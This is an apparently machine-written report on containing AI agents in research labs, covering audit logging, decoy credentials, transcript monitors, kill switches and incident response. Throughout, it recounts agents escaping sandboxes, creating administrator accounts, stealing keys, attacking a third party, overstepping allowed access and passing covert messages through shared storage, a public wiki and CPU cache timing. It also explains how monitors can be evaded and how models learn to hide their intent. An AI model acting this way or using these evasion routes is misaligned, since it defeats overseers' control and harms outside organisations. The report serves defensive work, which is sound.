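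Anthropic says that these cases had minimal effects and were much less serious than the intrusions it had reported earlier. They still show why a list of permitted sites is not enough. A gateway that blocks requests that send data would have stopped both forms. It might not have protected the university's tool, because people normally use such a tool by sending data to it.

The company has updated its web tools to detect and block unsafe behaviour. It says the updated tools blocked every reported case in a test, but its engineers already knew about those cases. Removing live access is more reliable for now because it does not require recognising the behaviour.

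### How separate runs communicate

Two agents can communicate without a network link if one can change something that the other can see. The easiest way is through shared writable storage. The agents do not have to run at the same time, because a note left there stays until someone deletes it.

OpenAI found that this usually began when an agent wrote a note to a shared service, either as an aid to its own memory or to test whether the service worked. Another agent would find the note, conclude that other agents were present and reply. OpenAI thinks that rewarding agents during training for working together through its official collaboration tool made them more likely to communicate through shared services when they had no such tool.

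Files that agents leave behind can also give later agents access. On July 19, agents based on a different model from the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack searched OpenAI's mirror. In parts of its cache that anyone could read, they found signing-key material and code left by earlier agents, and used them to regain administrator access.

Agents can also leave notes for one another outside the laboratory's own machines. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the researchers reconstructed deleted pages from the site's edit history. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, describes the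 site as a message board that OpenAI had known about for weeks without disclosing it. Closing all the shared storage inside the laboratory does not stop agents from communicating if they can post to any public website.

A shared channel makes rare discoveries much more dangerous. Suppose each of the example laboratory's 24,000 daily runs has a one-in-10,000 chance of finding a weakness in the mirror. On an average day, two or three runs find one. If the runs are separate, that knowledge disappears when they end, but if the first run to find a weakness can leave a note, every later run that reads it can use the weakness too.

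### Removing, restricting or copying a shared service

A laboratory can prevent this by removing a shared service, making it read-only or giving each run its own copy.

| Treatment | Does it stop messages between runs? | Does it close the route to the internet? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the service | Yes, through that service | Yes, through that service | Tasks fail if nobody has prepared what they need |
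| Make it read-only | Only if requests leave no visible trace | Only if the service cannot fetch anything | Checking every operation the service offers |
| Give each run a copy | Yes, if the copy disappears after the run | Only if the copy cannot fetch anything | Storage and memory |

Read-only access is harder to achieve than it sounds. After OpenAI restricted requests to its mirror in July, agents left messages in folder names rather than in files. OpenAI also describes a case in which an agent puts a message in the address of a page it requests, and the address then appears on an index that other agents can read. Even an ordinary cache changes when someone reads from it, because it stores a copy of what they requested. A later user may notice that the item loads faster.

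A strict version of the rule is that nothing one run does may change what another run can observe. Computer scientists call this noninterference. Few real services achieve it completely, since two runs that use the same server can at least slow each other down. But the rule is definite enough to test. Testers can make one run send every kind of request the service accepts, then check whether a second run can detect any sign of it.

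A separate copy for each run avoids most of these problems, and the copies can share most of their storage. If the example laboratory's mirror holds 500 gigabytes of packages, 1,000 full copies would take up 500 terabytes. The runs can instead share one unchangeable set of files, with each run's own changes stored separately. If a typical run changes 100 megabytes, all 1,000 together need another 100 gigabytes. Each copy also needs memory for its server program, and that memory may cost more than the storage.

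On July 20, OpenAI blocked access to the mirror, and it later removed the mirror from the research environment. That was sensible during an emergency, when nobody could be sure what else agents had found. The example laboratory has time to treat its two tiers differently. Its hacking evaluations have fixed tasks, so it puts the packages for them in their images and provides no mirror. Routine coding tasks keep a read-only mirror that has no route to the internet.

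Runs can still communicate through the hardware they share. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache* describes a test in which OpenAI asked agents in separate virtual machines to exchange secrets without a network link or shared file. The agents succeeded by changing how quickly the processor's cache returned data. This is much harder than finding a note, because the agents had been told to cooperate and first had to agree on a code. OpenAI now monitors for such behaviour. A laboratory can also put the runs that most need separation on different physical machines.

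### Limits on outgoing data

Limiting the speed of connections that have to stay open can make large thefts of data difficult. In May 2025, when Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 security standard, it announced preliminary limits on how fast data could leave the environments that hold its model weights. Under such limits, copying the weights either takes a very long time or produces unusual traffic that security systems can block.

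The time needed to transfer data is the amount of data divided by the transfer rate. One terabyte is 10^12 bytes, so transferring it at one megabyte a second takes a million seconds, or about 11.6 days.

| What leaves | At 1 MB/s | At 10 kB/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 terabyte of weights | 11.6 days | 3.2 years |
| The example laboratory's 140-gigabyte checkpoint | 1.6 days | 162 days |
| A 2-kilobyte credential | 0.002 seconds | 0.2 seconds |

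The limit only delays a theft, so its value depends on how soon someone notices. If the example laboratory takes three days to notice an unusual transfer, a thief can copy its entire checkpoint at 1 MB/s, but less than 2 per cent of it at 10 kB/s. A thief who accepts a somewhat worse model may be able to cut the file to a quarter of its size first by reducing the precision of the weights. At 10 kB/s, copying a one-terabyte checkpoint would then take about nine and a half months instead of 3.2 years.

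The limit also has to cover total outgoing traffic. If 1,000 sandboxes may each send 10 kB/s, together they can send 10 MB/s, or 140 GB in less than four hours.

A server limited to 10 kB/s can send roughly 1,700 words of English a second, enough for about 55 simultaneous users if the model writes 30 words a second for each. A company with millions of users therefore needs a much higher limit on its serving machines, which also hold the weights. It can require their replies to go through a gateway that passes only text of a plausible length, and keep the strict limit on everything else.

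Bandwidth limits protect against the theft of model weights, but no practical limit can stop a credential from leaking or a command from reaching another company's server, because both are smaller than most ordinary messages. Bandwidth limits would have done little to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, in which small requests caused most of the harm. Protecting third parties therefore depends on the list of permitted destinations.

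### Disconnecting a data centre

An air gap removes the physical connection between systems, whereas the controls described so far leave it in place and use rules to govern what passes through it. The US government's definition, which D-Central's *Air-Gapped AI* quotes, requires that two systems have no physical link and that no data passes between them automatically. VIDIZMO, a software vendor, explains that an operator can add an exception to even a strict firewall by writing a new rule, but an air gap has no rule to change. Data crosses only on physical media that someone carries, or through a device that passes it in one direction.

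An air gap around a training cluster would have stopped the July attack on Hugging Face and the September 20 incident, whatever flaws the agents found in the mirror or the resolver. It would also keep out a remote attacker with a stolen password. It would not prevent agents inside the cluster from exchanging notes, an employee from taking a disk out of the building, or a harmful package from arriving with the approved ones.

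According to UNN, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that this protection would effectively require research teams to work inside the data centres, wherever those are. He called this a huge overhead and said it was unclear whether the security benefits would justify it for a company that acted alone. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer wrote on X that training runs need many tools and other resources, and that thousands of researchers are constantly creating, changing and testing environments.

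The engineer's argument is a good reason to connect researchers to the cluster, but a weaker reason to give the agents internet access, which OpenAI now considers unnecessary for training. However, the two connections are hard to separate completely, because an agent that takes over the cluster may be able to use the researchers' connection. A company that keeps that connection therefore has to rely on rules again.

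The air gap also has to enclose the inference service and the trainer, because reinforcement learning constantly passes data between them and the sandboxes. Researchers outside would need one controlled path to send in jobs and another to receive results, and the results path could carry stolen data out.

OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* argues that model weights have to be online to be useful. This is true of a released model, which has to serve customers, but less true of a model in training or a stored backup. RAND's highest security level requires complete isolation only for stored weights, where isolation is less inconvenient.

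For the example laboratory, the amount of work lost to disconnection depends on how many researchers have to use the disconnected machines. If disconnection took an hour a day from each of its 40 researchers, it would lose the work of five people. If it disconnected only the machines for hacking evaluations, which four researchers use, it would lose the work of half a person and have to buy enough GPUs to run the model in the same room. The laboratory would accept that loss and expense to test another company's frontier model with the model's safeguards off. For its own modest models, it relies on the gateway and the outer firewall.

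## Logging and auditing access

When the example laboratory's gateway refuses a connection, the laboratory still has to find out which of 1,000 agents made the attempt and what that agent was working on. The gateway also allows every permitted request, even from a thief using a stolen credential within its normal limits. The laboratory needs an audit log to investigate either case, and it must decide in advance what to record because it can't log events retroactively.

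### What to record

NIST's catalogue of security controls sets a minimum for audit records. Tarleton State University's *AU-3*, which applies the catalogue to the university's systems, lists six things a record must establish: the type of event, when it happened, where, its source, its outcome, and the identity of the people or objects involved. An older wording, reproduced in Tenable's *Content of Audit Records*, suggests also recording the access-control rule that the system applied. This is useful where one principal has several permissions. If an operator deletes a checkpoint, an investigator will want to know whether he used his ordinary permission to delete old checkpoints or the emergency account.

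For every command, connection and change, the laboratory records the principal, the run, the permission used, the target, the result and the time. It also keeps the full text of each command and the name of anyone who approved it. For each connection, it records the amount of data sent each way, and for each change, the file's hash before and after.

The table shows two possible records of the same event, in which an agent tries to save a file on the package mirror.

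| Field | Useful entry | Useless entry |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | Agent 14207, started by researcher 17 | "package-reader", an identity that 1,000 runs share |
| Run | Run 14207, task 882, model version 31 | Not recorded |
| Permission used | None; the mirror's rule allows only fetching | Not recorded |
| Target | Package mirror, new file "notes.txt" | Package mirror |
| Result | Refused | Error |
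| Time | 12 November 2026, 14:03:22.417 UTC | 14:03 |

If a log entry identifies the run and its task, such as task 882, an operator can open that run's transcript, stop the run and check whether other runs on the task tried the same thing. Without those details, the operator has to search 1,000 transcripts or stop every run. CSF Tools' *03.03.02* quotes an earlier NIST requirement that an organisation be able to trace each user's actions to that user alone, which is impossible if users share a credential.

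The machines' clocks also have to be synchronised. If each run takes about 42 actions, the laboratory's agents perform about a million actions a day, or 12 a second. A two-second difference between the mirror's clock and the gateway's can therefore put about two dozen actions in the wrong order.

A million one-kilobyte log entries a day take up only a gigabyte. The transcripts are larger, at half a megabyte per run, but still take up only about 4.4 terabytes a year. The laboratory keeps both for a year. Anthropic discovered its January incident in August, which it could not have done if it had deleted its transcripts after 90 days.

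### Protecting the record

An agent with administrator rights can switch off any logging inside its sandbox, so the laboratory collects its records outside the sandbox. The relay records tool calls, the gateway records connections and the scheduler records jobs.

Even a record made outside the sandbox can be misleading. If an agent has replaced a standard program in its sandbox with its own, the relay accurately records a command that looks harmless but does something else. Comparing independent records exposes some of these cases. For example, the relay's log might contain a request to list files while the gateway's log contains an attempt to connect to another machine at the same moment.

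The services that send records can add entries to the log store but cannot read, change or delete them. If agents could read the log, they could use it as another message board. An attacker who takes over the gateway cannot erase entries the gateway has already sent, but can make it send false entries, flood the store with junk or send nothing. The store therefore limits how fast each service can write, and each service sends a short entry every minute even when it has nothing to report. A missing entry raises an alert, and hacking evaluations stop if their logging stops.

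The log store also needs a separate administrator. The example laboratory's three operators control the cluster, so an operator who also controlled the log could sabotage a model and delete the evidence. The laboratory's log administrator is the person with authority to refuse a run, who has no operator rights. The log store has its own login system so that someone who takes over the cluster's login service cannot use it to create an account on the store. Write-once storage prevents anyone, including the administrator, from deleting entries for the full year.

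### How a hash chain reveals an alteration

A hash chain lets someone check the log without trusting the person who runs it. Each entry contains the hash, or digest, of the previous entry. If *E*ₙ is the text of entry *n* and *H* is the hash function, the entry's digest is *D*ₙ = *H*(*E*ₙ, *D*ₙ₋₁). Each digest therefore depends on every earlier entry.

| Entry | Event | Digest of the entry before | Own digest |
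|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mirror refuses a file from run 14207 | 0000 | 8c2f |
| 2 | Operator 2 deletes checkpoint 310 | 8c2f | 51ae |
| 3 | Researcher 17 starts job 96 | 51ae | d7b4 |

Suppose operator 2 breaks into the log store and changes entry 2 to blame operator 3. When a checking program recalculates that entry's digest, it gets 3e90, but entry 3 still contains 51ae, so the program reports an alteration. Removing entry 2 would cause a similar mismatch.

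A careful intruder would also put 3e90 into entry 3. That changes entry 3's digest, say from d7b4 to a615, but the three entries agree with one another. To catch this, the laboratory sends the latest digest every ten minutes to another organisation, which stores it where none of the laboratory's operators can change it. The stored copy is still d7b4, so the intruder's version fails the check.

The chain cannot reveal that an entry was false when a service wrote it, or that a service never recorded an event. It also does not protect entries newer than the last digest sent outside, so an intruder who acts quickly can rewrite up to ten minutes of entries. No one can recover the original text from a digest, so the laboratory still needs a backup of the log.

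### Alerts, reviews and reconstruction

Some events are rare enough to justify an immediate alert every time. At the example laboratory, these include a new administrator account, a change to the gateway's rules and a service that stops logging. OpenAI is introducing a common baseline for monitoring identity, networks and the control plane across its research environments. This matters because agents can exploit the environment with the weakest monitoring. The alerts OpenAI received before July also show that someone must be responsible for stopping the run.

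Other problems show up only when someone compares records over weeks. A permission review compares existing accounts with approved ones. On July 20, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. An automatic comparison can find such accounts within a day, even if nobody noticed when they were created. The example laboratory runs one every night, and once a month it withdraws permissions unused for 60 days.

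Asking a manager to confirm every permission works less well, because people soon approve long lists without reading them. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026), users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved about 93 per cent of permission requests and paid less attention to each one as the requests multiplied. The laboratory's monthly review therefore shows managers only new permissions and unusual access. If a researcher who normally reads two checkpoints a week reads 30 in one night, her manager asks her why before suspecting misuse, since she may have a deadline.

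After an incident, investigators use the log to reconstruct what happened, which often means matching records from several organisations. Hugging Face's investigators had found the internet name of OpenAI's package mirror and the third-party account where OpenAI's agents kept files in their own records. These matches supported the conclusion that both companies were looking at the same attack. The example laboratory therefore records the full name of every outside destination and practises checking whether any of its machines has contacted a given address in the past year.

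Keeping records does not help if nobody searches them. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026) reports that Anthropic's review began in July with hacking evaluations that were supposed to have no internet access, and later expanded to web-search tests, internal use and training environments. The expanded review found incidents that a search limited to hacking evaluations would have missed. In one, an unreleased research model could not open a practice copy of a government form, so it submitted the form on the real agency's website. In another, a model accepted a website's terms of use on the user's behalf to access data.

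### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential is a password or key that grants no access and that no legitimate process uses. Any attempt to use it raises an alert. Legitimate work almost never triggers these alerts, so nearly all of them deserve attention. OpenAI included "deception-based tripwires" among the detection measures it was adding after the July incident.

The example laboratory hides one decoy in its code repository to catch an intruder who copies the code and searches it for passwords. It puts another beside the checkpoint store's settings. Its routine sandboxes can reach only the mirror, so the decoys there look like a mirror administrator's password, and the mirror is set up to detect them. Each run gets a different decoy, so an alert identifies the run the password came from, even if another run uses it. A decoy is a random string and a line in a database, so creating 24,000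 a day takes few resources.

Decoys would probably have caught OpenAI's agents, which repeatedly looked for credentials and tested those they found. Decoys would not have revealed the message board in May, because agents posted to it with a credential they were supposed to have. An insider who knows where the decoys are can also avoid them, so the laboratory tells only two people their locations.

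If using a decoy credential lowers a model's score in training, the model may learn to recognise decoys and go on using real credentials. The laboratory therefore varies the decoys' appearance and does not use the alerts as a training signal. A decoy may also tempt an agent that would otherwise never have found a password, especially if its task is impossible. In that case, the laboratory partly caused the alert by planting the decoy, but the alert still shows that the agent was willing to use a credential nobody had given it.

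### Monitoring agents' actions and reasoning

Fixed rules and decoys miss harmful actions that use ordinary permissions, so developers also use other AI models to read agents' transcripts. OpenAI aims to monitor the reasoning and actions in every workload where a model is connected to tools.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 29, 2026) describes a system of four automated layers followed by a human response. The first layer consists of activation probes, small classifiers that look for suspicious patterns in the numbers inside a model as it produces each word or part of a word. OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible and accepts false alarms, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. A random 5 per cent of the activity that the probes don't flag also goes on for review, which makes it possible to estimate what they miss.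 If this sample contained two real violations, the probes would have missed about 40 in total, although an estimate based on two cases is very rough.

In the second layer, a model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. Training runs for the most advanced models, and all internal use of Codex, skip the probes and start at this layer. The model checks them at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work to save space. If it finds something suspicious, an investigating agent in the third layer reconstructs the sequence of events. This agent can look up the purpose of an evaluation and run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence. OpenAI uses separate investigators for security incidents, such as an escape from a sandbox, and for alignment problems.

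OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much compute as the inference it covers, though the figure varies widely between workloads. The company will not pass the cost on to customers, and it did not disclose what share of its total computing it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

At that rate, if the example laboratory used 100 GPUs to run its agents' models, it would need about 20 more to monitor everything. If a tenth of the work was in its upper tier, it would need only about three to monitor all of that tier and a random 5 per cent of the rest. But this arrangement would mostly miss routine tasks, which is where OpenAI's trouble began. The laboratory therefore also monitors any lower-tier run that has had a request refused. It still needs the random sample, because an agent that finds an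 open connection may not have any requests refused.

OpenAI has expanded its monitoring coverage in stages. By August 18, it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and for all other use of Astra with tools. By late October, the system covered all internal Codex traffic and most workloads for models more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. METR estimated that only about 75 to 94 per cent of internal agent traffic involving GPT-5.5 or stronger models was eligible for monitoring, CNA reports. That figure describes the system on or before July 21, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

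When OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from July, the new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The escape on September 20 is better evidence because nobody knew about it in advance. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Both results come from OpenAI. A response in 18 minutes is fast enough to interrupt an attack that takes days, but an agent can send thousands of requests in that time.

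Anthropic's classifier for escape attempts blocks an action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It also covers aggressive probing and unexpected internet access. But it classifies each action without information about the result or what the agent does next, while later review can use the whole transcript. Anthropic uses both, and its *Risk Report* (2026) treats them separately, as blocking interventions and asynchronous monitoring.

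A monitor also needs a description of what the agent is allowed to do. In a hacking evaluation, the agent's task is to break into the practice target, but breaking into any other machine is a violation. Anthropic therefore asks its testing partners to give their monitors the scope of each exercise.

Written reasoning is valuable evidence because models often state their plans openly. But OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) found that penalising a model for its "bad thoughts" did not stop most of the misbehaviour and taught the model to hide its intent. This gives developers a reason not to use their monitors' findings in the training reward. Anthropic modified the version of its classifier used in reinforcement learning so that models would have no incentive to evade it.

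A laboratory can discard a flagged attempt instead of giving it a low score, which removes the direct penalty, but training will still reward any successful cheating that the classifier misses. A model may also write misleading reasoning without having learned to hide anything, as Mythos 5 did when it classified a real environment as simulated. A monitor that also checks actions and network records is more likely to catch such cases.

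### Ten violations in a million actions

Suppose ten of the laboratory's 1,000,000 daily actions are violations. Its detector catches 99 per cent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless actions.

| | Actions | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Real violations | 10 | About 10 |
| Harmless actions | 999,990 | About 1,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | About 1,010 |

Only about one alert in 100 is real, because harmless actions are so much more common than harmful ones that even a tiny error rate produces many false alarms. If each alert takes five minutes to check, the laboratory needs more than ten people to do 84 hours of checking a day. Those people will also come to expect each alert to be false.

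Detecting the last 1 per cent of violations would catch one more every ten days and would not reduce false alarms. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01 per cent would reduce the total to about 110 alerts, one in 11 of them real. The false-alarm rate matters even more for a classifier that ends tasks automatically. At 0.1 per cent, it would wrongly end about 4 per cent of the laboratory's runs, which may be acceptable for hacking evaluations but would disrupt routine work.

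Grouping alerts by run helps because a real escape attempt usually takes several suspicious actions. If false alarms were independent, a system with 24,000 runs a day, each of 42 actions, would produce a run with three false alarms only about once every four days, so such a run would deserve immediate attention. In practice, false alarms also come in clusters, often because an ordinary tool behaves in a way that looks suspicious. Grouping alerts by cause lets a person review each cluster together. If 800 of the day's 1,000 false alarms came from 20 such causes, about 230 cases would remain.

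Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes a product for Anthropic's customers, in public beta since November, that looks for patterns across several requests. Attackers can divide an operation into steps that each appear harmless, so a detector that examines one request at a time may not flag any of them.

Priority scores can determine which records people review first. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude assess the safety of each conversation immediately after replying and give it a priority score for human review. Claude Fable 5 flagged 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger classifier had classified as potentially harmful, and 94 per cent of the high-priority ones, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The conversations it missed were therefore mostly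 less serious. Because the test compared it with another classifier, it would not reveal harm that both missed. The test also used customers' conversations, where misuse may be more common than violations are among a laboratory's agents. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, a million harmless actions would produce 10,000 false alarms.

If the example laboratory's ranking put nine of the ten real violations among the top 30 cases, one person could find them in two and a half hours. The tenth would be among the other 200. The laboratory checks 20 of those at random each day, partly to test whether the ranking still works. It also reopens a group of familiar false alarms whenever the tool that causes them changes, because a real violation could otherwise go unnoticed among them.

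People also make better decisions when they have fewer to make. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes using classifiers to reduce the number of actions that users have to approve. A laboratory can use the same approach to send its staff fewer and better alerts, provided that someone keeps checking what the classifiers let through.

### Staff privacy and secrets in the log

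A log that can identify a malicious researcher also records when all researchers work, what they read and which of their jobs fail. A manager could use it to compare employees' output or find out who has been reading about other employers. The laboratory tells its staff what it records, limits the log to its own systems and forbids using it to judge performance. Entries identify people by number instead of name. Only the log administrator can look up a name, and only with a second person's approval.

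Most alerts can omit what people and agents wrote. In Anthropic's customer product, alerts contain neither prompts nor responses. Help Net Security reports that the customer stores the conversations in its own cloud account and encrypts them with its own keys, and that on the provider's side only automated systems can read them. The example laboratory's alerts similarly contain only the run, the rule, the severity and a reference to the transcript. Anyone who opens the transcript has to give a reason, which the log store also records. This adds a few seconds per case, which is worthwhile because it discourages idle reading.

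Secrets get into logs when a researcher types a password into a command or an agent prints a credential it has found. Transcripts of hacking evaluations can also contain working attacks, so someone who steals the log may gain more than they would by taking over a researcher's account. Before storing an entry, the laboratory replaces each recognisable credential with a hash calculated with a secret key. Investigators can then find every use of the same credential without being able to use it. An ordinary hash would protect the credentials less well, because a thief could hash millions of likely passwords and look for a match.

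Some secrets will get past this filter, and write-once storage then makes them hard to delete. The laboratory therefore encrypts the content of each entry with a different key and keeps the keys in a separate store. If someone discovers a password in an old entry, the log administrator can destroy that entry's key so that nobody can read the password. The hash chain still passes its check because it covers only the encrypted text, which has not changed. The administrator needs a second person's approval, because destroying a key can also destroy evidence.

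## Stopping a run and revoking access

After an alert, a run continues until a person or a program stops it. During the September 20 escape through DNS, a person at OpenAI acknowledged the alert within 18 minutes. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

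### The order of work

The example laboratory keeps a written procedure for serious alerts, because people who work out the order of steps during an incident can easily destroy evidence or leave a way back in.

| Step | Why it comes at this point |
|---|---|
| 1. Stop the workload | An agent that is still running can undo the other steps |
| 2. Cut its connections | Programs that the agent started may still be running |
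| 3. Revoke its credentials | Other runs or outside machines may hold copies |
| 4. Preserve the evidence | Rebuilding destroys it |
| 5. Find what else the agent touched | The evidence shows where to look |
| 6. Rebuild what nobody can trust | A partial rebuild could leave a way back in |
| 7. Finish telling those affected | The full facts are now available, though the first warnings go out much earlier |

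OpenAI's agents created administrator accounts for themselves and could have replaced any that responders deleted while the agents were still running. However, stopping a model does not stop the programs it has started. OpenAI's technical report describes a script that agents left on Hugging Face's servers, which checked for new commands every five seconds. The laboratory therefore also blocks the sandbox's connections at the gateway.

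A stolen signing key remains dangerous until the service stops trusting it, even if the attacker's accounts are deleted. Agents stole the signing key of OpenAI's mirror on July 13, and six days later others used the leftover copy to regain administrator access. Replacing a key also invalidates every legitimate token it has signed, which could interrupt all 1,000 current runs at the example laboratory. The laboratory accepts this interruption because each run can get a new credential within seconds. A leaked credential also needs to be revoked, even if it has been deleted from where it appeared. TechSpot reports that another OpenAI model published a researcher's GitHub token in a public repository, where anyone could have copied it before it was removed.

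Leaving a machine on to preserve its contents delays wiping it and gives any remaining program more time to act, but switching it off loses whatever was in memory. With a microVM, the laboratory can avoid this choice by pausing the machine, copying its memory and disk, and then discarding it. Copying the package mirror takes longer, about 17 minutes for 500 gigabytes at 500 megabytes a second, and the mirror stays disconnected until the copy is finished. The copies may contain working credentials and attack code, so the laboratory keeps them in storage that no agent can read.

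Warning people quickly can similarly conflict with giving them a reliable account. On July 20, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about stolen credentials before it had established what its agents had done there. That was the right order, since Hugging Face could replace the credentials without knowing the whole story. TechSpot reports that an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian Medicare statistics portal in June, but that the authorities heard about it only in September. OpenAI says it found no evidence of access to individual patients' records.

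### Who may stop a run

The staff on call on June 27 knew that agents were misusing the mirror, but advised that the run could continue. Their uncertainty seems to have been a reason for that advice. Under the new rule that OpenAI announced on August 18, a likely violation of a critical security boundary alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

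The 30 minutes start when the alert reaches the teams. OpenAI aims to send the alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system first detecting the activity, so a run could continue for an hour without anyone breaking the rule. In that time, the example laboratory's 1,000 agents would perform about 42,000 actions.

Staff are on call around the clock for the most severe alerts, and any of them is authorised to end the experiments concerned. OpenAI is also working on a way to terminate evaluations automatically if nobody responds within a short period, and eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic in severe cases. The events of September 20 suggest that it matters what stops the response timer. If acknowledging an alert stops it, the run can continue indefinitely while someone investigates. The example laboratory's timer stops only when someone records a decision to continue.

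Restarting a run needs stricter rules than stopping one. The laboratory lets any researcher pause any run, but after a serious alert only the person authorised to refuse runs can approve the restart. That person first reads all earlier alerts about the same model, task and shared services. At OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July 5 response lacked information that other staff already had. A researcher could use the pause button to obstruct a colleague, so the log records who pressed it and why.

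### The cost of stopping too often or too late

When an alert turns out to be false, pausing the run disrupts work much less than terminating it. When OpenAI's monitor for its long-running model pauses a session, the user can examine the session and then let the model continue.

Pausing is worthwhile when the chance of harm is greater than *C*/*L*, where *C* is the cost of the pause and *L* is the cost of letting a harmful run continue. The example laboratory would lose 3,200 working hours, or $320,000 at $100 an hour, in the two-week stoppage considered earlier. The table compares two kinds of pause, assuming a GPU costs $3 an hour.

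| What the laboratory pauses for two hours | Cost | Chance of harm that justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| One agent run, using a tenth of a GPU | $0.60 | About 1 in 530,000 |
| All agent runs, idling 100 GPUs and ten researchers | $2,600 | About 1 in 120 |

These thresholds would be lower still if they included harm to other organisations. The laboratory therefore lets its monitors pause single runs automatically, even on weak evidence, but has people decide whether to pause everything. Staff who see hundreds of false alarms may start to press "continue" without looking, a risk of automatic pauses that the table leaves out. A run's one-hour credential can also expire during a pause, so the relay has to issue another when the run resumes, or the task will be impossible to complete.

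On July 19, OpenAI's security tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, but responders did not begin stopping the ExploitGym runs until 17:37. In between, at 14:43, agents began reading the company's stored secrets, which included credentials for the security tool's own sensors. By 16:00 they had full control of one of the machines beneath the mirror, and at 16:48 an agent created another administrator account. If the 30-minute rule had applied to that alert, the pause would have come about two hours before agents began reading the secrets.

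### A stop that the agent cannot block

An agent with administrator rights over a cluster may be able to cancel a stop command that passes through the cluster, or restart its job afterwards. To work, a stop must therefore depend on something the agent does not control. The best candidate is the model's output, because the agent cannot choose its next action without it.

OpenAI announced a system of this kind, called Control Room, on November 9. It connects every research workload that uses model output, including training, evaluation and data processing, according to the company's statement in Infostart's *35 másodperc alatt állíthatja le az elszabaduló AI-t az OpenAI új rendszere* (2026). *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how it works. Control Room gives each job a unique ID, which the job attaches to every request for model output. The inference engine, the software that runs the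 model, then checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. After a stop order, the engine refuses the request.

OpenAI put the check in the inference engine because researchers constantly change the code of their own jobs, and that code exists in many versions. The inference software is more uniform, so there are fewer places where someone could accidentally leave the check out.

A stop takes up to 35 seconds because the engine briefly stores each permission instead of checking again for every request. OpenAI is trying to reduce this delay to zero. At the example laboratory, each of the 1,000 agents acts about once every 86 seconds, so a single agent would usually take no more than one action during the delay, but all of them together would take about 400. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds start when Control Room receives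 the order, so they do not include the time people spend deciding. OpenAI has not published independent tests of the system or said how often it has been used to stop a job.

If Control Room becomes unavailable, the engine refuses all requests, which is called failing closed. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, Control Room already applied to research on frontier models at launch, and OpenAI planned to extend it to other research within days. Failing closed means that an agent that takes down the service also cuts off its own model, but a fault in that one service can halt all the company's research.

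In December 2024, OpenAI had an outage when a new telemetry service, which collects data about how machines are running, overwhelmed the control plane in most of its large clusters. In the post-mortem that Willison quotes, OpenAI explains that running workloads can largely continue without the control plane. If operators had been able to stop jobs only through the control plane, they could have lost that ability while the jobs kept running.

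After the laboratory cuts off the model's output, the job's other code may keep running, as CIOL notes. A program in the sandbox could try to get instructions from another company's model, much as the agent did on September 20 when it queried a public chatbot. The laboratory therefore also shuts down the sandbox from the host and closes the sandbox's connections at the gateway, using accounts that no agent can reach.

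### Stopping every run of one kind

When several runs share a weakness, responders need to stop all of them without looking up each one. The example laboratory's scheduler labels every run with its task, model version, tier and the shared services it can reach. An operator can then select every run that uses model version 31, or every run that can reach the mirror. Agents cannot edit the labels. When one agent starts another, the new agent receives the same labels and job ID, so that stopping the first also stops the second.

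The operator blocks new launches before stopping the current runs, because many schedulers automatically restart a job that has failed. On July 20, OpenAI made ExploitGym fail whenever anyone tried to start it and removed it from the index of available evaluations. OpenAI is also developing tools to stop evaluations across the company by workload type, agent type or task.

Choosing the right category can be difficult. The agents that regained administrator access on July 19 used a different model from the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so stopping only the latter would have missed them. OpenAI then imposed a much broader pause on its frontier models in the research clusters, covering any run that could execute code or use tools with possible internet access. It soon restored a limited way to run code safely, then reviewed the workloads one by one, giving priority to safety and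 alignment research.

### The clean-up after July 20

OpenAI's responders removed the agents' 22 administrator accounts in the first hours of July 20. They also shut down six pods (groups of containers) that agents had started, and disabled 311 repositories, the storage areas on the mirror that agents had used for messages. Disabling a repository stops agents from using it without necessarily destroying its contents. Those contents can be valuable evidence, as the copy of the message board was for METR.

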